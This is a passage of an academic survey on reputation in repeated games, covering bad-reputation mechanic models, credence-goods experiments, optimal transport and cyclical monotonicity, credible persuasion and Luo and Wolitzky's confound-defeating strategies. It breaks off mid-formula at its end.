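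A good adviser who receives signal 1 must weigh a better decision now against more influence later. With these numbers, Morris's payoff formulas imply that a good adviser tells the truth if the second decision matters at most about twelve times as much as the first, and sometimes lies if it matters more. If the second decision is important enough, the adviser's first-period advice conveys no information in any equilibrium.

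The breakdown is complete even though the good adviser has more to gain from standing out. Lying hurts the good adviser only by damaging the current decision. As good advisers report 0 more often, the decision maker pays less attention to the report, so lying does less damage and good advisers have less reason to avoid it. Meanwhile, the bad adviser gains less from reporting 1, and in the end both behave alike.

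The problem persists even though the decision maker in this game eventually learns the state and can check the advice against it, because the decision maker still doesn't know what the adviser knew at the time. Morris notes that reputational concerns could enforce honesty if the adviser could prove afterwards which signal they had received, or if the signal were always right. The good adviser could also tell the truth in this two-signal model if bad advisers were equally likely to be biased in either direction, because neither report would look worse than the other.

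Reputation can also help in Morris's model. Concern for the future can make a bad adviser report more honestly (the "discipline effect", in Morris's terms), and the decision maker may learn whom to trust (the "sorting effect"). If the good adviser also tells the truth, as happens when the first decision matters more than the second, letting the decision maker learn about the adviser is beneficial overall. The mechanic game lacks the discipline effect when the bad mechanic is committed to replacing engines, because motorists cannot change that mechanic's behaviour.

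### Which games have this problem

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine's *When is reputation bad?* (2008) identified a class of "bad reputation games" in which a patient player does no better than if everyone stayed away. The main conditions are easiest to follow alongside the mechanic example.

| Condition | Mechanic game |
|---|---|
| Short-run players can leave, and the public record then reveals nothing about the long-run player's strategy | Motorists can stay away |
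| They take part only if a "friendly" strategy is likely enough | The probability of honest repair must be at least 1/3 |
| Some visible results are likeliest under an unfriendly strategy, but friendly strategies also produce them | New engines |
| Another strategy, the "temptation", makes these results rarer and every other result more common | A tune-up for every car |
| Leaving is the worst that short-run players can do to the long-run player | The mechanic gets 0 |

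The last condition rules out games in which opponents can impose a harsher punishment. There, the threat of that punishment after a suspiciously good result could deter the long-run player from giving in to the temptation, and a good equilibrium might exist.

Ely and colleagues derive a simple test for whether their theorem on harmful reputation applies to an expert with private information. There must be a decision that the expert makes after some signals but not all under every acceptable rule. Replacing an engine qualifies, because motorists will hire only a mechanic who sometimes replaces engines and sometimes doesn't. The theorem does not apply to the deterrence game, although fighting looks similar there, because a potential attacker has no way to leave.

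When players can stay away, later players may learn less because, as Ely and colleagues point out, staying away conceals what the long-run player would have done. Fudenberg and Levine's counting argument relies on sceptics seeing conduct that surprises them, but if a sceptical motorist stays away, neither he nor anyone else sees a repair. As in the purchase game, staying away is therefore a 0-confirmed best response to honest repair, and the old lower bound does not protect the mechanic.

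Customers' ability to leave isn't enough by itself to put a game in this class. Ely and colleagues prove that a game can't belong to the class if everyone observes the long-run player's action perfectly whenever someone takes part. This doesn't exclude the mechanic game, because the mechanic's action is the whole rule for choosing a repair after each diagnosis, and a repair reveals only part of that rule. Their theorem also doesn't cover games with two possible public results and a single customer who either takes part or leaves, if the customer's payoff depends only on what is publicly visible. In those games the long-run player would have to treat customers better to avoid bad-looking results, whereas the mechanic can improve the visible record by treating them worse.

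Reputation can also be harmful without hidden diagnoses. Ely and colleagues describe a teacher who chooses whether to teach well and whether to manipulate student evaluations. Good teaching earns a good evaluation 90 percent of the time and bad teaching 10 percent, but manipulation always produces a good one. The teacher loses more by manipulating than a good evaluation is worth, so in a single period a rational teacher would teach well and leave the evaluations alone. But if there is a small chance that the teacher is a bad type and many students are still to come, a patient teacher wants to avoid even one unlucky evaluation. Students realise that a teacher who manipulates evaluations has no reason to teach well, so they stay away.

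### Possible ways out

Ely and colleagues also consider a mechanic whose diagnosis is wrong with a small probability ε, when later motorists see both the repair and whether the car runs afterwards. If ε is 1 percent, a new engine that fails multiplies the odds of the bad type by 100, because half of a bad mechanic's new engines fail but only 1 percent of an honest mechanic's do. A new engine that works multiplies the odds by about 1.01, so it doesn't restore the mechanic's reputation. An honest mechanic still has reason to fear unlucky failures and can still avoid them by never replacing an engine. Their theorem therefore implies that the mechanic's payoff goes to zero as the mechanic becomes more patient, for any positive ε, however small.

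This result depends heavily on the mechanic being "sufficiently patient". For any fixed discount factor, the theorem's upper bound on the mechanic's payoff becomes uninformative as ε shrinks. In practice, good information about outcomes may well solve the problem for a mechanic who is patient but not extraordinarily so.

A mechanic could also give motorists money. With a 1 percent chance of the bad type and the payoffs used above, a gift of slightly more than 0.5 would make the first motorist willing to hire even a mechanic who ignored the diagnosis. The bad type gives nothing, so one gift proves that the mechanic is rational, and he can make honest repairs from then on. A smaller gift achieves nothing if it doesn't bring in anyone who would otherwise have stayed away. The gift works because motorists can see its value directly, while they have to take the value of a repair on trust.

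*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, a later article in *Economic Inquiry*, examines motorists who see only the mechanic's recent history. If they see many periods, reputation remains bad, because bad signals drive customers away and the lack of business then drives away more. If they see only a few, they never learn enough to change their decisions, so the mechanic has no reason to mislead them, but reputation is useless. No length of memory in between lets motorists learn something valuable without also giving the mechanic a reason to mislead them.

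Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when customers also have long-run objectives. Later work on delegation found another way for experts to avoid such losses when their past information stays hidden.

### How much belief in honesty would repair it

The harm from reputation in Ely and Välimäki's model may depend on which types of mechanic the motorists consider possible. They consider a mechanic who is committed to needless repairs but not one who is committed to honest ones. In Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, any positive probability of the Stackelberg type was enough for reputation to help the long-run player. Ely and colleagues add a type that always does the right repair.

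With *u* = 1 and *w* = 2, a good equilibrium exists if this type has a probability above 1/3, because motorists then come even if they expect the rational mechanic to ignore the diagnosis. The rational mechanic can rule out the bad type by giving the first car a tune-up, whatever repair it needs, and then earn 1 in every later period. At δ = 0.99, this is worth at least 0.985. The general cutoff is (*w* − *u*)/(*w* + *u*), which approaches 1 as wrong repairs become more harmful. With *u* = 1 and *w* = 2, nobody ever hires the mechanic if the bad type has a probability above 2/3.

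Between these extremes, the theorem covers priors in which the honest type is rare enough relative to the bad one. Let μ_B and μ_H be the prior probabilities of the bad and the always-honest types. For the mechanic game with these payoffs, the condition in Ely and colleagues' theorem works out to

μ_H ≤ (1/6) × μ_B^0.72.

| Probability of the bad type | Highest probability of the honest type that the theorem allows | Honest types per bad type |
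|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60% | 0.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.022% | 2.2 |
| 0.0001% | 0.00079% | 7.9 |

The last column grows without bound as both probabilities shrink. The bad outcome can therefore occur even when motorists think an honest type is many times more likely than a bad one, provided they are almost certain that the mechanic is rational. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so reputation may also be bad somewhat above these limits.

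Wolitzky explains that the chance of being mistaken for the honest type doesn't help a mechanic who is one engine replacement away from losing all future business. Both the honest type and the bad type would replace the engine. Only a tune-up separates the mechanic from the bad type, so the temptation to do one is as strong as before unless honest types are common enough to keep motorists coming anyway.

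The general theorem gives a much looser bound on how patient the mechanic must be. In renegotiation-proof equilibria, the mechanic's business collapsed at any δ above 3/4. With the same payoffs and a 1 percent chance of the bad type, the payoff bound for all Nash equilibria falls below the honest payoff of 1 only if δ is within about one billionth of 1. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, so the true threshold could be far lower, but the theorem alone does not show that a mechanic with a realistic discount factor would lose everything in every equilibrium.

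### Experiments with experts and customers

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (2010), Brit Grosskopf and Rajiv Sarin varied whether short-run players could see a long-run player's past choices. They used some games where theory predicts that this should help and others where it should hurt. They found that reputation was seldom harmful, and that it helped less than theory predicts. When protecting a reputation conflicted with treating the other player well, concern for the other player had the greater influence.

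That last finding matters for the step where the mechanic does a useless tune-up. Suppose a mechanic dislikes harming a customer so much that a wrong repair feels like a loss of 10 instead of 2. The wrong repair is then worthwhile only if the discount factor is above about 0.92, rather than 0.75. A modest aversion to cheating people could therefore keep many subjects honest, and if short-run players expect this, they have no reason to leave. Of the experiments discussed here, this one is closest to the theory because it varies the visibility of past choices and allows for harm as well as benefit.

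*The Economics of Credence Goods*, a 2011 article by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, reports a much larger experiment with 936 participants. Its 2×2×2×2 design varied whether sellers were liable for providing good enough quality, whether they had to charge for the quality they actually provided, whether customers could identify the sellers they traded with, and whether sellers competed. Liability had a large effect on efficiency, while the rule about charging had only a minor one. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference.

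These sellers could profit from fraud, so the experiment tests whether reputation disciplines dishonest experts. The mechanic in Ely and Välimäki's model doesn't want to cheat anyone and misbehaves only to avoid looking like a cheat. Customers also have different information in the two settings, since those in the experiment recognise a seller from an earlier trade, while motorists in the model see a list of every repair. The weak effect of reputation in the experiment is evidence against relying on it to keep experts honest, but it is little evidence about whether reputation makes honest experts behave worse.

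Students may also behave differently from professionals. In *Car mechanics in the lab*, Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2014) ran a credence-goods experiment with real car mechanics. In providing too little service and overcharging, the mechanics responded to the market's rules broadly as students did, but they sold more unnecessary services. If anything, this supports motorists' fear of needless repairs. It gives no sign that mechanics withhold necessary repairs to seem honest.

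Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, tested the question in the field with undercover visits to garages in a test vehicle. The investigator knew the car's condition and could judge the repairs, which ordinary customers usually can't. Schneider used matched pairs of visits to compare how garages served a customer who might come back and one who would not. Garages often missed real faults or recommended needless work, and the prospect of repeat business did little to improve the repairs.

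Customers in Schneider's study could not see the diagnoses, much as in the mechanic game, but a garage that hopes to see the same driver again has a different incentive from one that cares about a public record strangers will read. A closer test would give experts the same interests as their customers, publish every repair but no diagnosis, and let customers leave. To separate wrong repairs that experts chose for the sake of the record from ordinary mistakes, it would also have to compare how the same experts treat the same diagnoses when nobody will see the record.

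## 1987 to 2024: deviations that leave the visible record unchanged

The mechanic benefits from a useless tune-up because later motorists see it. A long-run player can also change the rule behind the record without changing the record itself, for example by fighting less often after signal *d* and correspondingly more often after *c*. Later opponents can't respond to this undetectable deviation, so it affects only today's payoff. Economists first worked out which rules make such deviations unprofitable in problems about prices, voting and advice, where nobody was building a reputation.

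### Same record, same future

In the deterrence game, suppose that opponents cooperate and the long-run player fights in 10 percent of periods. Let *q* be the share of periods in which the player fights after *c*. To keep the total at 10 percent, the player must accommodate after *d* equally often. The average payoff is then

(0.9 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × *x* + *q* × *y* = 0.9 − *q*(1 − *x* − *y*).

| Rule | *q* | Payoff, case one | Payoff, case two |
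|---|---|---|---|
| Fight after every *d* (Stackelberg) | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Fight at random, 10% of the time | 0.09 | 0.873 | 0.927 |
| Fight after one *c* in nine, never after *d* | 0.10 | 0.870 | 0.930 |

All three rules produce the same record. Each fight that the player moves from *d* to *c* lowers the player's payoff by 0.3 in case one and raises it by 0.3 in case two.

Luo and Wolitzky give a general argument that, after any record that can arise in a Nash equilibrium, the rational type must use the rule that earns the most today among those with the same marginal. If it used a less profitable rule, switching to the most profitable one would raise today's payoff and leave the probability of every future record unchanged, so the original rule couldn't have been a best response.

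The argument establishes when the player fights, but not how often. It doesn't need commitment types or short-run opponents, and Luo and Wolitzky point out that it applies equally to games with several long-run players. It does require signals to be independent across periods, because otherwise opponents could also learn something about the signals from the order of the actions.

### The transport problem

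Finding the most profitable rule with a given marginal is an optimal transport problem. Let ρ(*x*) be the frequency of signal *x*, φ(*y*) the frequency of action *y*, and *u*(*x*, *y*) the payoff from taking action *y* after signal *x*. The player chooses how often each pair occurs, γ(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0, to maximise

Σ γ(*x*, *y*) *u*(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over all pairs, subject to

- Σ γ(*x*, *y*) = ρ(*x*) for every signal *x*, summing over actions, and
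- Σ γ(*x*, *y*) = φ(*y*) for every action *y*, summing over signals.

As Fahli and Galichon (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport in Economics*, a planner who assigns workers to firms faces the same problem, as does a shipper who moves goods from warehouses with given stocks to shops with given orders. In each case the totals on both sides are fixed and only the pairing can vary.

For a small example, suppose that signals 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, actions 1, 2 and 3 are too, and the payoff is the signal times the action. If each signal leads to a single action, there are six possible pairings:

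| Action after signals 1, 2, 3 | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (sorted) | 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 + 2 + 9 = 13 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 |

By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any random rule that uses the three actions equally often is a weighted average of these six pairings, so it earns less than 14 unless it is the sorted pairing itself.

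### Cyclical monotonicity

Listing every pairing soon becomes impractical, since ten signals and ten actions already allow more than 3.6 million. Cyclical monotonicity is a test that looks only at the pairs in use. Take any list of such pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), and pass the actions around in a circle, so that each signal gets the next signal's action and the last signal gets the first one's. The pairs in use are cyclically monotone if this never raises the total payoff:

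*u*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + … + *u*(*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*x*₁, *y*₂) + … + *u*(*x*ₙ, *y*₁).

Signal-action pairs are strictly cyclically monotone if exchanging actions among the signals lowers the player's total payoff whenever this produces a different set of pairs. Such an exchange never changes the frequency of any signal or action, so a player who could gain from it would have a profitable, undetectable deviation.

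It is tempting to check only exchanges between two signals, but this can miss a profitable deviation. Suppose that the player currently takes action 1 after signal 1, action 2 after signal 2 and action 3 after signal 3, with these payoffs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Signal 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Signal 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The player earns 0 under the current pairing of signals and actions. Swapping the actions for any two signals gains 1 after one signal and loses 2 after the other, for a total of −1. But switching to actions 2, 3 and 1 after signals 1, 2 and 3 gains 1 after each signal, for a total of 3. If the signals are equally common, the player gains 1 per period on average, and the visible record stays the same.

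For finite problems, an arrangement solves the transport problem if and only if the pairs it uses are cyclically monotone. Luo and Wolitzky prove that an arrangement is the only solution if and only if its pairs are strictly cyclically monotone. Uniqueness requires strict cyclical monotonicity because, if some exchange does at least as well, the player can shift a little weight around the cycle and get a second arrangement with the same marginals and no lower payoff.

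The other direction follows from comparing an arrangement that passes the strict test with any rival that has the same marginals. Some pair (*x*₁, *y*₁) occurs less often under the rival. Because the marginals match, *y*₁ must occur more often with some other signal *x*₂, so *x*₂ must occur less often with some other action *y*₂, and so on. There are finitely many pairs, so this chain closes into a cycle. Shifting the rival's weight back around that cycle raises its payoff, so the rival can't be a solution.

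### Rochet's prices

Jean-Charles Rochet brought this condition into economics with *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). The paper is about a seller who wants each type of customer to choose a particular bundle of goods, but can't tell the types apart. Types differ in how they value the bundles, and each customer chooses the bundle that maximises value minus price. Rochet proved that the seller can set prices that lead every type to choose its intended bundle if and only if the assignment of bundles to types is cyclically monotone.

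The cycle of three above shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose the signals are customer types and the actions are bundles. Type 1 values bundle 2 at 1 more than bundle 1, so bundle 2 must cost at least 1 more. By the same reasoning, bundle 3 must cost at least 1 more than bundle 2, and bundle 1 at least 1 more than bundle 3. Bundle 1 would then have to cost at least 3 more than itself. In general, adding up the customers' requirements around a cycle cancels the prices.

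Proving that the condition is also sufficient is harder. *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (Rochet, 2024) describes the result as an extension of a theorem in convex analysis by Tyrrell Rockafellar, who encouraged Rochet to generalise it. Researchers later looked for settings where simpler tests are enough. According to Rochet's survey, Saks and Yu showed in 2005 that checking exchanges between two types is enough when there are finitely many outcomes and the possible types form a convex set. The three isolated types in the example don't form a convex set.

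A hypothetical bonus also helps to explain what a record can do. Suppose the long-run player in the deterrence game received a bonus for every fight, whatever the signal. The player would fight after *d* if the bonus was at least *y*, and would accommodate after *c* if it was at most 1 − *x*. In case one, any bonus between 0.4 and 0.7 therefore leads to the Stackelberg strategy. In case two, no bonus does, because it would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.3.

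In the repeated game, better treatment from later opponents after a fight replaces the bonus. Those opponents see the fight but not the signal, so this reward must be the same after *c* as after *d*. In case two, no reward or punishment for fighting can give the rational player a reason to fight exactly when the signal points to an attack.

### Why supermodular payoffs lead to sorting

If signals and actions each have a natural order, there may be no need to check long cycles. A payoff is strictly supermodular if, for any higher signal *x*′ > *x* and higher action *y*′ > *y*,

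*u*(*x*′, *y*′) + *u*(*x*, *y*) > *u*(*x*′, *y*) + *u*(*x*, *y*′).

Suppose an arrangement isn't sorted, so it sometimes pairs the higher signal *x*′ with the lower action *y* and the lower signal *x* with the higher action *y*′. The player can swap the actions in a small share of these pairs without changing either marginal, and by the inequality this raises the payoff. When the payoff is signal times action, the gain from a swap is (*x*′ − *x*)(*y*′ − *y*), which explains why the fully reversed pairing earns 4 less than the sorted one.

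No unsorted arrangement can therefore be optimal. Since the transport problem has at least one solution and there is only one sorted arrangement for given marginals, that arrangement is the only solution. It assigns the lowest action to the lowest signals until that action's frequency is used up, then moves on to the next action. A signal may be split between two actions. For example, if signal *d* appears in 10 percent of periods and the player fights in 20 percent, then under the sorted rule in case one the player fights after every *d* and after one *c* in nine.

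Applying this to the deterrence game means ranking *c* above *d* and accommodating above fighting. Fighting lowers the payoff by 1 − *x* after *c* and by *y* after *d*, so the payoff is strictly supermodular if *x* + *y* < 1, as in case one. In case two, *x* + *y* > 1, so the payoff is submodular and the best arrangement pairs fights with peaceful signals.

If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the sum of a term that depends only on the signal and a term that depends only on the action, every pairing of signals with actions that has the same marginals earns the same payoff. All of these pairings pass the weak test, but none passes the strict one if there are at least two signals and the player uses at least two actions. When signals or actions differ in several respects, such as the size and source of an attack, there is generally no single order to sort by, but cyclical monotonicity is the condition that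 still applies.

### Quotas on reports

In the examples so far, the player chose the marginal. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) studies what happens when someone else imposes it. The paper starts from the premise that people often exaggerate how much they care about a decision. If a group faces many similar decisions, it can limit how often each member may claim to care strongly.

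In one example, two people must choose between options *a* and *b*. Each privately values *b* at 2 more, 1 more, 1 less or 2 less than *a*, with equal probability. They want to choose the option with the higher total value and toss a coin if there is a tie. In a single decision, someone who values *b* at 1 more would claim 2 more, because this raises the probability of *b* from 5/8 to 7/8 if the other person is honest.

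Suppose that they face many such decisions and must report each of the four values in exactly a quarter of them. If they report 2 where the true value is 1, they must report 1 somewhere else, perhaps where the true value is 2. The payoff from each decision is the true value times the probability of getting *b*. Honest reports on these two decisions are therefore worth 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375, while swapping the reports yields 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 2.125. The total payoff is highest when higher reports go with higher true values.

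Jackson and Sonnenschein generalise this to any number of people and any finite set of options. They assume that preferences are independent across people and decisions, that each person's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from each decision, and that the group's decision rule is efficient, meaning that no other rule would on average make someone better off and nobody worse off. As the number of decisions grows, every equilibrium of a suitable quota mechanism without monetary transfers gives each person an average payoff close to what they would get under the rule if everyone reported honestly.

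If the group's decision rule is efficient, no one can gain by rearranging their reports. If one person could gain by systematically swapping reports, the group could build the same swap into its rule. Everyone else would face the same frequencies of reports as before, so they would lose nothing, and the original rule would not have been efficient.

Quotas force some lies because people's true types rarely match them exactly. Jackson and Sonnenschein claimed an equilibrium in which people lie as rarely as the quota allows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gives a counterexample. Someone of types A, A and B in three decisions must report A, B and C once each. Reporting A, C, B takes one lie, but if type A finds the outcome for C terrible, the person prefers A, B, C, which takes two. With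 *m* possible types, people may lie up to *m* − 1 times as often as the quota requires. The share of lies still goes to zero as the number of decisions grows, so the theorem holds with this looser bound.

### Advice from someone who knows the state

A receiver can also impose a quota by no longer listening to an adviser who exceeds it. In *Dynamic sender–receiver games*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2013) analysed a game in which an adviser (the sender) observes a changing state and sends a message each period to a receiver, who then acts. The receiver never sees past states or payoffs. Both players are long-lived and patient, and there are no commitment types.

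In their simplest example, the state each period is L or R with equal probability, independent of other periods, and the receiver wants to match it with action *l* or *r*. The sender gets 2 from *r* in either state. From *l* the sender gets 1 in state R and an amount between 1 and 2 in state L, here 1.5. If the sender and receiver play only once, the sender always wants *r*, so the receiver ignores the message and chooses *r*, which gives the receiver 1 on average.

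In the repeated game, the receiver can divide time into long blocks and follow the messages until the sender has sent either L or R in half of the block's periods. For the rest of the block, the receiver plays the action used less often so far. The receiver therefore plays *l* half the time, and the sender can influence only when. Honest messages earn the sender about (1.5 + 2)/2 = 1.75, random ones 1.625 and reversed ones 1.5. The receiver's payoff rises from 1 to about 1.5, but the sender earns less than the 2 it would have earned if the receiver had never listened.

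Renault and colleagues prove that very patient players can achieve, in equilibrium, any payoffs that meet two conditions:

- Honest reporting is the sender's best rule among all those that produce the same frequency of messages.
- The receiver earns at least as much as by ignoring the messages.

The theorem assumes that the players observe a public random number each period, and that some payoffs meet both conditions strictly. For independent states, and for some persistent ones, no other equilibrium payoffs are possible.

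The first condition does not depend on how common each state is. Even if L occurs only once in a hundred periods, every false report of R in state L still requires one false report of L in state R, so the comparison is still between 1.5 + 2 for two honest reports and 2 + 1 for two false ones. With more states, the condition is that no permutation of the reports raises the sum of the sender's payoffs over all states.

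The receiver has to keep acting on the advice as agreed, and does so because the sender would otherwise stop giving useful information. In *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026), the sender never sees the receiver's actions, so it can't respond this way. The sender's equilibrium payoff there can't exceed the commitment payoff calculated at the long-run frequencies of the states.

### Credible persuasion

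A university may publish how many As, Bs and Cs it awards without showing how it decides who gets them. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2024) ask what a sender can communicate when the receiver sees the distribution of messages but not the rule that produced it. They call a disclosure policy credible if the sender can't gain by switching to another policy with the same distribution of messages, given how the receiver responds to each message.

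In one of Lin and Liu's examples, 30 percent of a dealer's used cars are good. A buyer will buy a car if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. If the dealer could commit to a policy, it would do best to pass all the good cars and an equal number of bad ones, so that buyers are just willing to buy a car that passes.

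In a second example with the same proportions, the sender is a school. It gets 2 when an employer hires a strong student, 1 when the employer hires a weak one and 0 otherwise. The school's best policy is also to pass 60 percent of its students, half of them strong.

| | Best policy with commitment | Undetectable deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30% good, 30% bad | 60% bad |
| Fail | 40% bad | 30% good, 10% bad |
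| **Dealer's payoff** | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| **School's payoff** | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The policy is credible for the school, which would lose by placing weak students instead of strong ones, but not for the dealer, who gains by selling only bad cars and keeping the good ones. An honest dealer would face the same problem, because passing only the good cars earns 0.6, while passing the same number of bad cars instead earns 0.9. Buyers foresee this, so the dealer can't sell any cars under a credible policy and is left with 0.3.

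Lin and Liu's main theorem reduces credibility to the transport problem. A joint distribution of states and receiver's actions can arise from a credible policy if and only if both the receiver wants to take each action given what its message implies and the state-action pairs in use are cyclically monotone for the sender's payoff. If the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular and the receiver's is submodular, as with the dealer and the buyer after relabelling, useful communication is impossible. If both are supermodular and the receiver has only two actions, the sender can do as well as with full commitment.

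With more actions, a shared order isn't always enough. Lin and Liu give an example with two states and four actions in which both payoffs are strictly supermodular. To benefit from persuasion, the sender would have to induce two actions that the receiver takes only when unsure of the state, so each would have to occur in both states. But when actions and states are paired in order, only one action can occur in both. The sender therefore can't credibly do better than revealing nothing.

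These results apply to a single round of disclosure about a very large population, where the receiver knows the exact distribution of messages. Lin and Liu show that a finite sample with quotas on messages approximates this case when both sides' best choices are strict.

Their definition of credibility allows ties. If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, every pairing of states and actions with the same frequencies gives the sender the same payoff, so every disclosure policy is credible. Ties cause more trouble for a reputation, because opponents who see the right frequency of actions could still expect a rational player to follow a different rule that gives the same payoff. Luo and Wolitzky therefore require the desired strategy to be strictly better than every other strategy with the same marginal.

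## 2024 and 2025: when a record of actions is enough

Luo and Wolitzky posted the first version of their theorem in November 2024, and *Econometrica* published the final version a year later. The theorem combines the two lines of work described so far. Observers learn to predict how often a player takes each action, and a rational player follows the most profitable of the rules that fit those frequencies. If the rule that the player wants to be known for earns strictly more than every other rule with the same frequencies, observers can work it out from those frequencies.

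### The general model

In some applications opponents move before the long-run player, and in others they move at the same time or afterwards. To cover all these cases, Luo and Wolitzky put three players in each period. Player 1 is the long-run player, and players 0 and 2 are short-run players.

1. Player 0 takes an action, which generates a private signal that only player 1 sees.
2. Players 1 and 2 act simultaneously, and their actions generate a public signal that everyone sees, then and later.

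Each player has finitely many actions, and there are finitely many signals. Player 0's payoff depends on the actions of players 0 and 1. The payoffs of players 1 and 2 depend on the private signal and on both their actions.

The deterrence game has no player 2. In other games, nature takes the place of player 0 and draws a state of the world with fixed frequencies. If player 2 responds after seeing player 1's action, as when a receiver hears a message, player 2's "action" is a plan that specifies a response to each possible message.

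Player 1 is either rational or one of a finite or countably infinite number of commitment types. One can view some commitment types as players with unusual preferences. Mailath and Samuelson point out that a type committed to a single action behaves just like a player who gets a payoff of 1 from that action and 0 from any other.

The model makes three assumptions about signals:

- Whatever player 0 does, every private signal has positive probability.
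- Player 2's action may change how likely each public signal is, but not which public signals are possible.
- Whatever player 2 does, the public signal statistically identifies player 1's action.

In the deterrence game, the first assumption means that the private signal is sometimes wrong. The calculations below show why this helps the long-run player.

The second assumption appears only in the published version. In Luo and Wolitzky's first version, each player's action generated a separate public signal, so player 2 couldn't affect the signal about player 1. The published model allows one public signal to depend on both actions, and the second assumption keeps player 2 from making some outcomes impossible. Taken literally, this assumption rules out a public signal that reveals player 2's action exactly, but adding a separate public signal about that action would not change the results.

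The third assumption requires that no mixture of other actions produces the same public signals as a given action. Suppose a state can hold back, threaten or fight, and newspapers report violence 20, 50 or 80 percent of the time, respectively. The assumption fails because always threatening leads to reports of violence equally often as holding back half the time and fighting half the time. It also fails in the mechanic game, because customers can stay away.

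### What the older bound guarantees

Fudenberg and Levine's lower bound is what the long-run player earns from a commitment strategy against the least favourable 0-confirmed best response. In the deterrence game, this response is to defect.

Suppose an opponent defects against the Stackelberg strategy, "accommodate after *c*, fight after *d*". Signal *d* then appears 90 percent of the time, so the player fights 90 percent of the time. A player who ignored the signal and fought with probability 0.9 would produce the same record. Against that player, cooperating earns the opponent 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35, while defecting earns 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. An opponent who believes the player ignores the signal therefore defects, and the record is consistent with that belief.

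Against a defector, the Stackelberg strategy earns the long-run player 1 when the signal is wrong and 0 when it is right. The old guarantee is therefore 0.1, while the Stackelberg payoff is 0.9. This guarantee is also below the minmax payoff in both cases. In general it is 1 − *p*, so it approaches 0, the lowest payoff in the game, as the signals become more accurate.

In games like case one, Fudenberg and Levine's lower bound is far too low. Luo and Wolitzky contrast this with the mechanic game, where the upper bound is far too high because the mechanic may earn nothing.

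### Confound-defeating strategies

A confound is a different rule that could produce the same public record. Luo and Wolitzky call a strategy *s*\* confound-defeating if, for every 0-confirmed best response to *s*\*, the pairing of signals and actions that *s*\* produces is the only solution to the optimal transport problem. This means *s*\* must earn strictly more in the current period than every other rule with the same marginal.

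The Stackelberg strategy must beat its confounds against every response that the record would never prove mistaken, including responses that the player hopes to discourage. In the deterrence game, it must therefore beat them both when opponents cooperate and when they defect. The next table compares three rules that all lead to fighting 90 percent of the time against a defector.

| Rule | *c* and A | *c* and F | *d* and A | *d* and F | Payoff, case one |
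|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight only after *d* (Stackelberg) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.100 |
| Fight 90% of the time whatever the signal | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.073 |
| Fight after every *c* and eight *d*s in nine | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.070 |

The player can move from the first rule to either of the others through a series of swaps. Each swap replaces "accommodate after *c*" and "fight after *d*", worth 1 + 0 together, with "fight after *c*" and "accommodate after *d*", worth *x* + *y* together, or 0.7 in case one. The player again loses 0.3 with each swap.

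The opponent's behaviour affects how often each signal appears, but not the comparison between 1 + 0 and *x* + *y*. The Stackelberg strategy therefore also beats its confounds against opponents who cooperate or randomise, and it is confound-defeating whenever *x* + *y* < 1. If *x* + *y* were exactly 1, all three rules in the table would earn 0.1 and the strategy would not be confound-defeating.

Since observers never learn the frequencies exactly, the proof of the theorem uses an equivalent definition that allows for small errors. A strategy *s*\* is confound-defeating if, for every ε > 0, there is some η > 0 with the following property. Take any η-confirmed best response to *s*\*, and any rule *s*′ that

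- differs from *s*\* by more than ε, but
- gives every public signal a probability within η of its probability under *s*\*.

Then a third rule produces the same public signals as *s*′ and earns strictly more in the current period. Luo and Wolitzky call *s*′ undetectably dominated.

Suppose a player in case one faces defectors and fights 89 percent of the time instead of 90. The most profitable way to do this is to accommodate after one *d* in ninety and otherwise follow the Stackelberg strategy. A player who fights at random 89 percent of the time has nearly the same record as a Stackelberg player but follows a very different rule, which is undetectably dominated.

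A limit argument shows that the two definitions are equivalent. If the second one fails, there is a sequence of rules, none undetectably dominated and all at least ε away from *s*\*, whose records converge to that of *s*\*. A subsequence of these rules converges to a rule that has the same record as *s*\*, solves the same transport problem and is still at least ε away. So *s*\* is not the only solution, and the first definition fails too. Conversely, any other rule that ties with *s*\* in the transport problem immediately violates the second definition. The limit argument needs the third assumption on signals, because only then do equal public signals imply equal frequencies of actions. Without that assumption, the second definition still leads to a payoff theorem, but it is harder to check.

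### The theorem

Let *V*(*s*\*) be the commitment payoff of *s*\*, calculated with the least favourable best response if opponents have more than one. Luo and Wolitzky's Theorem 1 has three conditions:

- Opponents give positive prior probability to a commitment type that plays *s*\*.
- The strategy *s*\* is confound-defeating.
- The strategy *s*\* is not behaviourally confounded, which means that no other commitment type in the prior could produce the same public signals while opponents are best responding to some strategy.

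If all three hold, then

lim inf *U*(δ) ≥ *V*(*s*\*) as δ → 1,

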